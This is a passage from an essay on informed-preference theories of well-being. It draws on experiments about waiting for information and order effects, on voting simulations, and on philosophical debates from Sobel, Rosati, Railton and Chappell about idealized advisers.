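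### Waiting for a fact

Bastardi and Shafir (1998), in *On the Pursuit and Misuse of Useless Information*, tested whether waiting for a fact changes what people do with it. They asked students to imagine that a good CD player was on sale for $120, half its usual price, but that their amplifier had just broken. One group of 93 knew that the repair would cost them $90, and 91 per cent said they would buy the player anyway. Another group of 109 would not find out until the next day whether a warranty covered the repair. They could buy, decline or wait, and 69 per cent waited. Those who waited then learned that they had to pay the $90. Across the whole second group, including those who had decided at once, only 55 per cent chose to buy the player.

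Most of these students had no need to wait. According to the sure-thing principle, which the statistician Leonard Savage proposed, someone who would choose an option if she knew that something was true, and also if she knew that it was false, should choose it without knowing. Nearly everyone would buy the player even with a $90 bill, and presumably without one. Yet when Bastardi and Shafir gave another group no chance to wait, only 74 per cent bought it.

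Bastardi and Shafir think that waiting for a fact draws attention to it and makes it seem decisive. A student who has put off buying until she knows about the bill, and then gets the bad news, takes it as a reason not to buy. If they are right, good news should push people the other way, and it did in another scenario, where students acted as loan officers and considered an applicant with an unpaid debt of $5,000. Of those who knew the amount from the start, 29 per cent approved the loan. Among students who waited to find out whether the debt was $5,000 or $25,000, and learned that it was $5,000, 72 per cent approved. When the alternative was $1,000 instead of $25,000, 29 per cent approved.

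The loan scenario is weaker evidence because a debt of $5,000 may simply look small next to $25,000. The CD player scenario is better, since both groups read about the warranty and the $90. Mentioning an uncertainty might still hint that it ought to matter, so Bastardi and Shafir wrote a version in which the uncertainty was resolved before anyone could choose. In that version 75 per cent bought the player, so a hint may explain part of the drop from 91 to 55 per cent, but probably not all of it. In another version, the students could wait because the shops were already closed. About as many waited as before, but 77 per cent of the whole group ended up buying, even though the facts and the delay were the same and only the reason for the delay was different.

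All of this was hypothetical, but Bastardi and Shafir also used real money. They told 133 students that another player would divide $10 with them, and that if they rejected the offer, neither player would get anything. Every student received an offer of $2. Of those who saw the offer straight away, 20 per cent rejected it. The others could commit to accepting before they knew whether the offer was $2 or $5, or wait to find out, and 35 per cent of them rejected the $2. Their raffle for a cassette player produced a larger gap, with 57 per cent of the first group entering and 23 per cent of the second, but it is harder to interpret because it involved only 45 students and over half of the second group declined before hearing the price.

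Professionals can also make different choices when given the same facts. *The Beguiling Pursuit of More Information* (Redelmeier, Shafir and Aujla, 2001) surveyed clinicians, including 171 dialysis nurses. Princeton University reports that 65 per cent of the nurses were willing to give a relative a kidney if they had first decided to take a compatibility test, compared with 44 per cent if they knew from the start that they were suitable.

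Later work has raised doubts about why people wait. In *Weighing waiting*, Duncan, Wengrovitz and colleagues (2007) reused two of Bastardi and Shafir's scenarios, with 160 students in each. In one, students considered registering for a course that a less popular professor might teach. Of those who did not know who would teach it, 48 per cent put off the decision, compared with 32 per cent of those who knew it would be the less popular professor, and the difference was not statistically reliable. When only one seat was left, 21 per cent of those who knew still delayed, but none of those who did not know did so. Duncan and colleagues think that people often delay because they lack confidence in their preference, and may not be waiting for the fact at all. If that is right, Bastardi and Shafir's groups may have differed in how long they thought about the choice as well as in when they learned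 the fact.

FORRT's *The Disjunction Effect in Choice under Uncertainty*, an entry in a database of replications, reports that in 2021 Ziano and colleagues repeated two of Amos Tversky and Shafir's related 1992 experiments, with mixed results. People were again willing to pay to postpone a decision until they had information that should not have affected it, but a second result, about choices between risks, did not replicate. Neither Ziano's team nor Duncan's tested whether people who wait for a fact then make a different choice because of it, which is the step that matters most for Ana.

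The CD player experiment would also be hard to repeat today because few students want a CD player. Shafir and Cheek describe a similar problem with another of Shafir's experiments, from 1993. After a close replication failed, they found that several features in the original scenarios had changed from attractive to unattractive or the reverse. They tested this explanation by updating the features, and the original results returned. Without such a test, blaming outdated scenarios would be too convenient an excuse for a failed replication.

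### When an early leaning changes how later facts look

In the aspirin and tamoxifen experiments, what people read last had more influence. *Role of order on search and treatment perceptions*, a 2018 paper on health information, calls this a recency effect. The opposite pattern, in which the first items have more influence, is called a primacy effect in the same paper, and it also has good experimental support.

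Suppose Ana reads about the benefit and begins to lean towards the tablet. When she then reads about the risk, it may worry her less than it would have without that leaning. Psychologists call this predecisional information distortion. *Assessing the sensitivity of information distortion to four potential influences* (Miller, DeKay and colleagues, 2013) measured it in 515 students. Most of them chose between two risky options. For some, these were treatments for a patient with a blood disease, and for others they were gambles, song downloads, air miles or political plans. The students received five pieces of information one at a time. The first strongly favoured one option and the fourth strongly favoured the other, and the experimenters swapped these two at random.

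After each piece, the students rated on a nine-point scale which option that piece alone favoured. A control group of 84 rated the same pieces without choosing between the options, and the options' labels kept changing so that no favourite could emerge. The distortion is the difference between the two sets of ratings. For example, if the control group's average for a piece was 5.7 and a student who was choosing rated it 4, she had shifted it 1.7 points towards one option.

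On average, students shifted their ratings of the later pieces by 0.41 points towards whichever option the first piece had favoured. The shift did not differ significantly between the five kinds of choice. Students chose an option 65 per cent of the time when the first piece favoured it and 38 per cent of the time when the first piece favoured the other option. Miller and colleagues estimated that a little over half of the first piece's influence on the choice came through the distorted ratings.

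The distortion shrank as students made four similar decisions in a row, but it persisted in the fourth. In a second experiment, with 214 people, the distortion grew when the earlier information stayed on the screen, apparently because rereading strengthened people's leanings. Letting Ana reread the front of the leaflet might therefore remedy her forgetting but increase the distortion. A third experiment, with 223 people, found that leaving out the rating questions made no significant difference to the final choices, so the questions probably did not cause the effect.

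In Strohmaier and Messerli's model, either the first figure or the last can have the most influence, and people in these experiments showed both patterns. Ana's brother therefore can't assume that the last thing she hears will influence her most, even if he is sure that the order matters.

A theorist who follows Harsanyi or Arneson can dismiss Miller's distortion as faulty reasoning, because a risk doesn't get smaller when someone starts to like the tablet. The control group also provides an estimate of how people with no leaning see the facts. In the aspirin experiment, one group was more willing to consent than the other, but without a similar standard, we can't tell from the results which group misjudged the treatment, or whether both did.

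### Learning what one has already chosen

People may also adjust what they want to fit what they believe they have chosen. The traditional evidence comes from experiments in which people rate some objects, choose between two that they rated about equally, and then rate everything again. The chosen object's rating tends to rise and the rejected one's to fall. Johansson, Hall and Chater (2011), in *Preference Change through Choice*, explain why this evidence is unsound, following a criticism by Keith Chen and Jane Risen. Researchers usually dropped people whose choice contradicted their first ratings (21 per cent of participants in the original 1956 experiment). Those people probably had weak preferences, so the people who remained had stronger preferences than a comparison group from which nobody had been dropped. Their later ratings would therefore be further apart even if choosing had changed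 nothing.

Johansson and colleagues avoided this problem with a card trick. Participants looked at two photographs of faces and picked the more attractive one. On some trials the experimenter secretly swapped the cards, handed over the rejected face and asked why the participant had chosen it. Most people did not notice. Some explained their choice by features that only the face in their hand had, such as earrings. When participants later saw the same pairs again, they picked the face they had originally chosen 93 per cent of the time on ordinary trials, but only 56 per cent after a swap. The experimenters decided which trials to swap, so this drop can't come from leaving out people with weak preferences.

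The trick gave people a false belief about themselves, so their total information changed even though the faces did not. A theory of informed preference can exclude such a belief as an error, but it would be harder to exclude a true one. For example, if the doctor asks Ana halfway through the consultation which way she is leaning, she will remember her answer, and the memory may affect what she wants at the end. It is uncertain whether this happens with medical decisions, since changing one's mind about a stranger's face has no consequences.

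### From groups to one person

Each participant in the aspirin experiment got only one brochure. Someone who has read about the benefits and then the risks can't forget both and start again in the other order. Because the brochures were randomly assigned, we can compare how many people would consent after reading each one, but we can't tell what any particular person would have done after reading the other brochure instead.

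In the earlier illustrative figures, 80 per cent consent when the risks come first and 64 per cent when the benefits do. If each person has a definite response to each brochure, many different populations could produce these figures, including these two extremes.

| Would consent after reading ... | Fewest people affected by order | Most people affected by order |
|---|---|---|
| either brochure | 64% | 44% |
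| only the one with risks first | 16% | 36% |
| only the one with benefits first | 0% | 20% |
| neither brochure | 20% | 0% |

At least 16 per cent of people are like Ana, and the order could affect as many as 56 per cent in one direction or the other. We would also see these figures if nobody had a definite response and each person had an 80 per cent chance of consenting after one brochure and a 64 per cent chance after the other. With more participants, we could estimate the two percentages more precisely, but we still couldn't tell which of these populations we have.

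For the same reason, finding no average difference doesn't show that the order is irrelevant to individuals. Suppose half of the patients would consent to an operation if they all read the risks first, and half would also consent if they all read the benefits first. The order might affect nobody, or it might affect everybody, with half of them consenting only if the risks come first and the other half only if the benefits do.

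We could learn more about Ana by watching her choose among different medicines several times, varying the order in which she sees the figures. If she nearly always followed the last figure, her brother would have good reason, based on evidence about Ana herself, to expect the same with the tablet. He would still be assuming that this decision is like the others and that practice hasn't changed her, even though practice reduced the distortion in Miller's students.

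### Estimating how informed people would vote

Researchers usually have no such series of decisions to study, so they look instead at similar people who already have the information. Political scientists have done this for decades to estimate how citizens would vote if they knew more about politics. Their aim can be very ambitious. Scott Althaus's book *Collective Preferences in Democratic Politics* quotes Jane Mansbridge's definition of people's interests as "the preferences that people would have if their information were perfect". For Mansbridge, perfect information includes what people would learn by living through the results of each choice.

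Larry Bartels produced the best-known estimates in his 1996 study "Uninformed Votes", which he describes in *The Irrational Electorate* in The Wilson Quarterly. He used surveys from the six American presidential elections between 1972 and 1992. Interviewers had graded how well informed each person was on a five-level scale, and Bartels converted the grades into scores from 0.05 to 0.95.

One could simply check whether informed people vote Republican more often and apply the same shift to everyone. Bartels thought this too restrictive, because information might make some kinds of voters more Republican and others more Democratic. His model therefore lets the effect of information depend on who the voter is. In simplified form, a voter with information score I gets the total

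z = I × (a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + ...) + (1 − I) × (b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + ...),

where the x's are characteristics such as age, income and race. The a's describe how these characteristics relate to voting among fully informed people, and the b's do the same for people with no information. The chance that she votes Republican is Φ(z), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. Once the a's and b's have been estimated from the surveys, we set I to 1 and recalculate.

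Suppose the first bracket is 0.5 for one voter and the second is −0.3. If her information score, I, is 0.5, then z is 0.1 and her chance of voting Republican is about 54 per cent. Raising I to 1 raises z to 0.5 and the chance to about 69 per cent. For a neighbour with a different job and religion, a higher score might lower the chance of voting Republican.

Bartels found that people's actual votes were about halfway between their simulated informed votes and coin flips. The individual differences did not cancel out across the electorate, since less informed voters were more likely than similar informed ones to support incumbents and Democrats. Althaus applied the same approach to policy questions in surveys from 1988 and 1992, and found that the public looked more progressive on some issues, and more conservative on others, than it would have if everyone had been equally well informed. But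 in later simulations that included the decision whether to vote, more knowledge mainly increased turnout and strengthened people's existing leanings, and the few changed votes largely cancelled out.

All these estimates depend on the assumption that less informed people, if they learned more, would vote like well-informed people with the same recorded characteristics. But people who follow politics closely may differ from their neighbours in ways that no survey records, such as being more argumentative or more trusting of newspapers. If such traits also affect how they vote, the estimated effect of information will include the effect of those traits.

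Deliberative polls provide a partial check on the regression because they actually inform people. The organizers recruit a sample of the public, give them balanced briefing materials, let them discuss the issues and then ask for their opinions. The polls and the regression gave broadly similar estimates for the same respondents across a range of policies, which gives some support to the regression's main assumption. The agreement is weaker evidence that either method captures the preferences Mansbridge's ideal describes, because neither well-informed voters nor people who have spent a weekend deliberating have lived through the results of every choice.

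The regression also leaves out how the well-informed voters became informed. Some read newspapers for years, and others grew up with parents who argued about politics at dinner. The simulated vote reflects the particular mix of ways in which these voters learned about politics. That may be good enough for predicting what a better-informed electorate would do, provided people would become informed in roughly the same ways.

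Ana's brother could try the same method. He might find a survey showing that, among patients of her age and health who know both figures, 70 per cent take the tablet. If most of those patients heard the figures from their doctors, he would learn a fair amount about how people like Ana respond to a consultation, but very little about how they respond to the leaflet.

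## What an informed self can tell us about the actual person

Suppose everyone agrees that Ana should learn about the tablet from her doctor. She would accept it after the consultation, so it is true that she would prefer the tablet if she knew B and R. This could still fail to help us in two ways. First, B and R are only figures. If being informed also means knowing what the lives open to her would be like, she may be unable to form a single view of them all. Second, even if she did form one, her well-informed self's wishes might be a poor guide to what is good for the actual Ana, who knows neither figure.

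### Comparing lives by living them

Sobel's *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009) explains why a theory might require more than figures. A woman desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible and that the marriage would fail. In a sense, she wants the marriage she falsely imagines, not this one. For Sobel, informed desires have authority because they respond to what the options are really like. The person therefore needs what Henry Sidgwick called a "perfect forecast" of each option, emotional as well as intellectual. A theory that can't guarantee such a forecast loses this reason for consulting informed desires.

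Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, had already argued that theories of this kind are unworkable. In a LessWrong post, crazy88 and a co-author trace much of the argument to the claims that a person can evaluate some lives only by experiencing them, and that living one life can bias a person's experience of another. Sobel later gave the example of first kisses. Each of us has many possible first kisses, but a judge who had tried several would not experience the next one as someone who had never kissed anybody would.

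Imagine a judge who lives Ana's possible lives one after another and remembers them all. In one life Ana moves abroad, and in another she stays in her town. Suppose moving abroad would seem worth 6 to someone who had lived no other life, and staying would seem worth 5. Each life owes some of its appeal to surprise, so it seems worth 2 less to a judge who has already lived the other. If the judge lives the life abroad first, she rates it 6 and staying 3. If she lives the life in town first, she rates it 5 and moving abroad 4. She prefers whichever life came first, even though she has lived the same two lives in either case.

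So route dependence comes back even after we have agreed on the consultation. Here the first life has the most influence, whereas in the toy model of shifting weights the last figure did. Ten lives could be compared in 3,628,800 different orders.

The same problem arises on a small scale in careful tests of ice cream. Sobel suggests that tasters might cleanse their palates between flavours, start each one equally hungry, and try the flavours in different orders. We could also vary the order of the lives and average the scores. Moving abroad would then score (6 + 4)/2 = 5 and staying would score (5 + 3)/2 = 4, which ranks them correctly for someone who lives only one life. But this works only because each life loses the same amount when it comes second. If moving abroad lost 4 and staying lost nothing, the averages would be 4 and 5. We would then recommend staying to Ana, who will live only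 once and would find moving abroad better.

The philosopher Don Loeb raised further doubts in 1995. Learning enough could take many lifetimes, and repeating similar experiences might leave the judge bored, bitter or indifferent. Her preferences might also keep changing as she learned more, in which case the result would depend on when she stopped.

### A judge who forgets

Forgetting comes closest to keeping one life from affecting how the next is experienced. Sobel therefore thinks the most plausible judge would lose her memory of each life before beginning the next, and get all her memories back at the end. In each life, for example, she would experience her first kiss without remembering any earlier ones.

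The informed self runs into trouble when she has to compare the lives she has lived. Suppose she was a soldier devoted to her regiment in one life and a pacifist in another, and each life seemed excellent to her while she lived it. When the memories return, she has to judge both lives from a single point of view. She may remember with embarrassment a parade she marched in with pride, and no longer be able to appreciate what she appreciated as a soldier.

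She could instead rely on the verdicts she gave at the time. Perhaps the soldier rated her life 8 out of 10 and the pacifist rated hers 7. But nothing guarantees that they used the same scale, any more than two different people would. If the judge decides by the outlook she has at the end, we need to know what gave her that outlook. If her memories come back one at a time, their order might still influence her, even though forgetting removed the influence of order while she was living the lives. A judge who first recalled the parade might end up with different sympathies from one who first recalled a peace march.

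Sobel also worries that the process might drive the judge insane. We could require her to stay sane, but crazy88 and the co-author point out that anyone similar enough to Ana to speak for her might go mad, in which case no suitable judge would meet the requirement.

A simpler obstacle to a single informed view is what Sobel calls the problem of too many voices. Ana at thirty and Ana at sixty may care about different things, so they might give conflicting advice even if both were fully informed. Favouring one age looks arbitrary, and balancing the two requires some way to weigh her concerns at thirty against those at sixty. Full information might make them agree, but someone would have to argue for that.

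### Whether one standpoint can take in the others

Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that the problem is more fundamental than memory. Norlin (1995), reviewing her paper, explains the problem by contrasting two choices. Choosing liquorice ice cream over peach leaves a person's tastes as they were, but someone choosing between becoming sympathetic to other people and staying stubbornly obtuse about them is deciding which of her sensibilities to develop and which to stifle. Normal people can fully appreciate either life only if they are already a certain sort of person. An adviser who could appreciate both would have to change so completely from one to the other that she would have no personality of her own on which to base a preference.

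Norlin replies that Rosati has shown only that such an adviser is hard to imagine, not that she is impossible. Ordinary people sometimes change from obtuse to sympathetic, and they can remember both conditions and prefer the second. But someone who has grown callous may remember her sympathetic years and think she was a fool. Both people have known both lives and prefer the one they ended up with, so finding an actual person with experience of both isn't enough. We would also have to decide in which direction she should have changed.

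A defender could say that Rosati asks too much. People easily compare chocolate and strawberry by tasting one and then the other, though they can't taste both at once. A judge with an excellent memory could compare lives two at a time, returning to each as often as she liked and forgetting the other whenever she did. She could give a life 2 points for beating another, 1 for a tie and 0 for a loss. Suppose she can't distinguish X from Y, or Y from Z, but is sure that X is better than Z. Then X scores 1 + 2 = 3, Y scores 1 + 1 = 2, and Z scores 0 + 1 = 1. These scores rank all three lives, even though she couldn't distinguish neighbouring ones.

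The points deal well with small differences that a judge can't detect. They don't help if the soldier's outlook would put the regiment first and the pacifist's would put it last, since we would still have to say which of them awards the points. We could avoid this by asking only which life felt better while Ana was living it. Judges who had gone through the same experiences should then agree. But Ana's preferences need not be about how her life feels. She may prefer knowing about a serious illness to being contented in ignorance. The judges could all agree that the ignorant life felt better without telling us which life Ana would prefer.

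It may also be possible to know what a life is like without living it. According to Sobel, David Lewis required only that the informed person have perfectly accurate powers of imagination, not that she know every truth. A good war novel can give a pacifist some idea of a soldier's pride. With better powers of imagination, she might understand it completely and still not share it. The sceptic's best answer is that being devoted to a regiment partly involves seeing it as worthy of devotion. If the pacifist doesn't see it that way, she hasn't fully imagined the soldier's experience, and if she does, she has adopted his values while trying only to understand them.

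How much this matters depends on the choice. Ana has swallowed tablets before and has been ill before, so she can probably imagine the next twenty years well enough to decide about this tablet. The problem is much worse for a theory that ranks every life she could lead. Norlin similarly argues that Rosati's arguments count against theories that require knowing everything about one's options, but not against theories that require only what the person is capable of knowing. A theory of the second kind may need only a rough ranking. In 2009, fifteen years after calling the full-information version unworkable, Sobel still considered informed-desire theories the most plausible ones available.

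A rough answer is also more acceptable to someone who uses informed preferences as evidence than to someone who uses them to define what is good for a person. crazy88 and the co-author make this point about Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition, which they take to be a way for an AI to find out what people value. They suggest simulating several versions of a person who have developed differently, and letting them vote and trade with one another. Nobody would have to live every life or lose her memory, but the proposal gives up the idea that there is one informed view to find. They admit that no version could compare her own life with all the others. Some versions might also badly misjudge lives they had not experienced.

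### When becoming informed changes what is good for her

Let us now grant that the informed Ana has one clear view of everything relevant. A simple theory would use it as follows:

X is good for Ana if and only if she would want X if she were fully informed.

Ana doesn't know B and R, so learning them would probably be good for her. But if she were fully informed, she would already know them and would have no wish to look them up. The theory therefore implies that learning them is not good for her. It gives the wrong answer because supposing that Ana is informed removes the ignorance that made learning them worthwhile.

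Philosophers call this mistake the conditional fallacy. We commit it when we explain a fact about someone's actual situation by what would be true under some condition, but overlook that the condition itself would change that fact or interfere with the result. Robertson (2003), in *Internalism, (Super)fragile Reasons, and the Conditional Fallacy*, credits Robert Shope with identifying it in many contexts in 1978.

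Experience can have the same effect as information. Robertson discusses Sobel's example of a food with a "singular taste", which everyone is glad to have tried once but nobody wants to try again. Ana has never had it, so she has a reason to taste it, but a judge who already knew the taste from experience would not. Sobel calls Ana's reason fragile because she would lose it if she became ideally informed.

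Sometimes the way a person learns makes her informed self a poor guide to what she has reason to do now. Hyun (2015), in *Internalism, Ideal Advisors and the Conditional Fallacy*, criticizes a theory by Kate Manne, on which a person has a reason to do something only if she would be at least somewhat motivated to do it after an ideal adviser had reasoned with her. Hyun describes Ms. Introvert, who gets lonely if she goes too long without company but needs weeks to recover from a single conversation. She has seen nobody for a long time, and her best friend from school is in town, so she has an excellent reason to call. But after talking with the adviser, she would have had all the company she could stand and would not want to call her friend, so Manne's theory implies that she has no reason to.

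Manne's strategy for similar cases is to consider shorter conversations. If a man is about to drink petrol that he takes for gin, an adviser could tell him only that the glass doesn't contain what he thinks, and he would then be keen to find out what it does contain. Hyun replies that even the shortest conversation would exhaust Ms. Introvert. But she could presumably read a letter from the adviser without getting tired, and she would still want to call her friend afterwards. Whether the fallacy arises can therefore depend on how the person gets the information, and a theorist who allows letters would avoid a problem that insisting on conversation creates. Changing the medium would not help with the leaflet, however, because any way of giving Ana the figures would remove her reason to look for them.

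### From example to advice

The usual remedy is to ask the informed person for advice instead of copying her. Railton proposed an influential version in his 1986 paper *Moral Realism*. We start with an actual person, A, and imagine giving her unlimited powers of thought and imagination, along with full information about her own body, mind, circumstances and history. The result is A+, who also makes no mistakes about how to get what she wants. We then ask A+ what she would want A to want, or more generally to seek, if she were to find herself in A's actual condition and circumstances. In outline,

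Something is good for a person if and only if their informed self would want the actual person to seek it, supposing the informed self were in the actual person's place.

Ana+ doesn't want to read the leaflet, but she could well want herself to want to read it if she were back in the kitchen, not knowing what it said. She could also recommend the food with the singular taste to anyone who had not tried it.

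Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels miserable and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie-Plus, his fully informed self, knows that Lonnie is dehydrated, that milk would make him feel worse, and that clear liquids would soon make him feel better. He also knows how unappealing Lonnie would find them. Even so, he might want Lonnie to want the clear liquids, which on Railton's account would make them good for Lonnie.

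Michael Smith distinguished the example model from the advice model in 1995 with a story about squash, which Egonsson (2006) retells in *Hypotetiska preferenser*. A player has just suffered a humiliating defeat and feels like hitting his opponent over the head with his racket. If he were fully rational, he would feel no such urge and would walk over to shake hands. On the example model, the actual player should do what his rational self would do, so he should walk over too. But he is furious and might hit his opponent if he did. On the advice model, which Smith prefers, he should do what his rational self would want him to do in his angry state, which is to smile and leave the court as quickly as possible.

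Advice from a fully informed self would also change Ana's problem. Her doctor can tell her only how likely the illness and the side effect are. If the facts about her body determine what would happen, Ana+ knows whether Ana would fall ill without the tablet. If Ana would stay healthy either way, Ana+ can tell her she doesn't need it. Ana would then have no use for the two figures, so it wouldn't matter which she heard first. But if the tablet would both prevent the illness and cause the side effect, Ana+ would have to weigh one against the other, and how she became informed might affect how she weighed them.

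Railton anticipates part of this worry. Making someone fully informed may disturb her psychology in ways that alter what we want to measure, much as asking people about their preferences can change the answers. A+ may also be unable to put aside the desires she has in her own circumstances when she thinks about A's situation. Railton concludes that we need a "perturbation theory", which would presumably let us correct for such effects, but he doesn't provide one.

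He also considers whether A+ would have definite enough desires. We can often tell how someone's desires would respond to a small change in her beliefs. Lonnie, for example, would stop wanting to satisfy his craving if he learned what milk would do to him. A large change could consist of many small ones, so we might be able to work out A+'s desires step by step from A's. Railton notes that this works only if the order of the steps doesn't affect the result, which he admits is "a big 'if'". In Ana's story the order matters, even with only two steps. Railton also suggests that people with similar beliefs tend to have similar desires, so fixing everything A+ believes might largely fix what she wants. That tendency would have to be very strong to guarantee one answer for Ana.

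For Railton, the liquids are good for Lonnie because of facts about Lonnie, including his dehydration and his tastes, not because Lonnie-Plus would want him to have them. The same facts explain why Lonnie-Plus would want this. We can therefore look at Lonnie's body directly, without imagining Lonnie-Plus in any detail. But the corresponding facts about Ana include a tendency to accept after learning in one way and a tendency to decline after learning in another. Looking at those facts directly gives us no reason to prefer either tendency.

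### What an adviser should aim at

Railton's formula leaves open how A+, the informed self, should decide what to want for A, the actual person. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, imagines an informed self who wants a life of leisure for himself and a life of hard work for his actual self. We would suspect this informed self of a perverse wish to see the actual person suffer, rather than conclude that hard work is good for him. Requiring the informed self to have goodwill would make the definition circular, because having goodwill towards someone means wanting to promote his well-being, which is what we were trying to define.

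Shemmer proposes instead that the adviser should give only advice that could in principle be justified to the actual person, or at least to someone the actual person has good reason to trust. Suppose your informed self undergoes a religious conversion that the information permits but does not require, and then wants you to convert too. It would be unreasonable for you to convert just because he wants you to. On the reading of Railton that Shemmer finds most successful, your informed self therefore can't reasonably want it for you. Shemmer thinks this reading gives definite answers, but they fall short of our ordinary idea of what is good for a person.

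Ana's consultation could raise the same problem. If it changed her mind by giving her evidence that the tablet works, she could pass that evidence on to the Ana in the kitchen. But if the doctor's manner simply made her care more about avoiding the illness, she could pass on only the fact that she now cares more. An Ana who had read the leaflet could say just as truthfully that she now cares more about the side effect.

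### The record nobody would play

Egonsson asks you to imagine that your daughter loves hard rock and wants a hard rock record for her birthday. You have good reason to think that classical music would give her deeper and more intense experiences if she gave it a chance, but you know she won't. If you go by what she would prefer if she were informed, you should buy her a classical record. She would never play it, though, so it is hard to see how owning it would make her life any better.

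The example counts strongly against the simple theory. Listening to Schubert might be good for the woman your daughter would become if she learned to like him, but the girl who opens the present differs from that woman in every way that matters to the choice. She lacks the informed preference that would let her enjoy the music.

The advice model may not solve this problem. The informed daughter knows that the actual one will leave the classical record in its wrapper, but Egonsson gives two reasons to doubt that she would tell you to buy the hard rock instead. One is that she might be a snob. Some people say they would rather be bored than entertained by bad television, and your daughter may have the same attitude when she says that she prefers silence to Schubert, even when listening would pass the time. If she knew Schubert's quartets as well as anyone could, she might prefer that her actual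 self get no pleasure from music at all than enjoy hard rock. Such attitudes belong to her personality, and becoming calm and rational need not rid her of them.

Egonsson's other reason, which doesn't depend on snobbery, is that the informed daughter might want the actual one to train herself to enjoy classical music. The actual daughter could do this if she wanted to, so it seems like good advice, even though she will ignore it. Asking what advice she would get if she requested it and was ready to listen means imagining a more receptive girl, so the present would again be for somebody who doesn't exist.

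A defender can answer this by asking a more precise question. You can choose which record to buy but not whether your daughter trains her ear, so we should ask her informed self which record you should buy, given that she won't train it. In Arneson's terms, we want her second-best preference. The informed daughter may wish that the actual one would study Schubert and still tell you to buy the hard rock.

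This reply does not address the snob, who knows exactly how much pleasure the hard rock would give and still advises against it. A defender could accept the result and say that the daughter's own values, properly informed, count against the record. That is easier to accept if the actual daughter already looks down on some of her own pleasures than if the disdain would appear only after years of Schubert. Shemmer's condition would also help if the informed daughter could not justify her disdain to anyone the actual daughter has reason to trust.

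### Why the actual person should listen

Rosati also questioned why anyone should care what her informed self wants. As Norlin explains it, an adviser who fully understood how Ana's bluntness hurts her friends would have to feel some empathy for them. If the actual Ana has none, the adviser's concern may mean as little to her as an imaginary chocolate-lover's wishes mean to someone who hates chocolate.

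Sobel thinks people are seldom so indifferent. Visitors to a town ask the locals which restaurants are good, and it would be strange to refuse to ask because the answer might give them new desires. If you would love butter pecan ice cream once you tried it, that connects it with you even if you don't want it now. This argument is convincing when the informed self has the same tastes as the actual person and only knows more about how to satisfy them. It is less convincing about empathy, because Ana's informed self has acquired a concern that Ana lacks.

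Rosati's own proposal adds a condition to the advice model. Something can be good for a person only if her better-placed self would care about it for her sake, and only if that fact would matter to the actual person under "ordinary optimal conditions". These are the conditions we already expect anyone to meet when judging her own good, such as being awake, free of drugs and hypnosis, thinking clearly, and not overlooking easily available information.

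Egonsson objects that the daughter may not meet even these conditions. If all her friends listen only to hard rock, the pressure to agree with them may amount to something like indoctrination. You might then disappoint her on her birthday because of what one hypothetical version of her would want, and because a second hypothetical version would respect the first one's opinion. Rosati could reply that in ordinary life we also discount what people say under heavy pressure, but the actual daughter would still be the one disappointed.

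Rosati also objected that full-information theories identify a person with the motives she happens to have, and so can't properly address what kind of person to be. Someone may have an ideal of herself that conflicts with most of her motives. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that we can count such ideals among her motives. If Ana is blunt but wishes she were kinder, an empathetic adviser represents something she already cares about, but Rosati's objection still applies if Ana has no such wish.

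### Someone who would rather die than decline

Railton's formula can go wrong even when the advice is good and its source is trusted, because it asks A+ to imagine finding himself in A's place. Chappell (2007), in *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?*, discusses an example in which A's strongest desire is never to lose any mental powers. If he ever became stupider than he had been, he would want to die. This is an extreme form of a fairly common attitude to dementia.

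Suppose A's mental powers score 100 and A+'s score 1,000, and both want never to decline. A has never scored higher than 100, so he has lost nothing and doesn't want to die. But to tell us what he would want in A's condition, A+ has to imagine falling from 1,000 to 100, and so he would want to die. The formula then implies that death is good for A, who is perfectly well. The remedy for the conditional fallacy is therefore open to the same fallacy, because supposing that A+ takes A's place creates a decline that never happened to A.

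Chappell reports two repairs suggested by Liz Harman. First, we could hold fixed the content of A's desire, which is to avoid falling below 100. A+ would then have no objection to being at 100. Second, we could ask A+ what he wants supposing that he is, and always has been, in A's condition. He would use his greater knowledge to think about that situation without treating it as a loss. Chappell compares this to children pretending to be someone else. A+ might know everything about logic and still conclude that, if he were A, he should take a logic course.

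Another paper Railton published in 1986 may already avoid the difficulty. In the wording Robertson quotes from it, the informed person only has to contemplate his present situation from a better standpoint, not imagine returning to it.

Harman's repairs are less effective against a related worry of Sobel's. A fully informed self might come to see ordinary life as so limited that the actual person would be better off dead, much as we might judge the life we would have after a severe brain injury. This adviser has a low opinion of ordinary life because she has known something far better, not because she has mistaken what anyone's desire refers to. We could ask her to suppose that she had never known anything better, but the more of her experience she sets aside, the less reason we have to consult her instead of the actual person. crazy88 and the co-author concede that their parliament doesn't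 clearly meet this objection either.

Chappell suspects that something has gone wrong whenever A+ recommends anything but what would best fulfil A's fundamental desires. If A+ has only more information and better reasoning about means, it is unclear where he would get new fundamental desires. A commenter on the post replies that learning a great deal could change a person's fundamental desires, and that Railton's account allows this if the change is a natural consequence of what the person learns. According to Chappell, Railton said much the same when asked.

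Chappell thinks that a desire isn't shown to be good for us just because we would naturally acquire it by learning more. Suppose that learning all the facts about snails would give us a fundamental desire to count blades of grass. This would look like a fault in our minds rather than a discovery about our good. The commenter suggests accepting that counting grass would then be in our interest, but adds that there is little reason to think our minds work this way. An informed person might also know that her new desire had a strange origin and want to be rid of it.

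It is easy to imagine a patient whose priorities shift because a doctor sounds reassuring, even if nobody starts counting grass after reading about snails. If Ana accepts the tablet for that reason, Chappell would say her new preference has no more authority than the urge to count grass. On the commenter's reading of Railton, the preference could still show what is good for her.

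## Choosing which way of learning counts

If the doctor's reassuring voice makes Ana care more about avoiding the illness, whether her new preference should count depends on what we think of the way she acquired it. A theory of informed preference could therefore include a rule about how people become informed, much as laboratories specify how to take a blood sample so that the result doesn't depend on who takes it. A route is admissible if the theory accepts it as a proper way of becoming informed. The rule needs to be justified as well as clear. "Ana must read the leaflet once, from front to back" is a clear rule, and under it she declines, but nobody has given a reason to prefer it to a rule that sends her to the doctor.

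### Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy

Richard Brandt spent almost a hundred pages of *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979) developing such a procedure. He called it cognitive psychotherapy, though it needs no therapist. As Sennett explains in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*, the person brings the relevant information to mind repeatedly, as vividly as possible and at suitable times. Brandt's rule is then:

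A desire is irrational if it would not survive cognitive psychotherapy, and otherwise it is rational.

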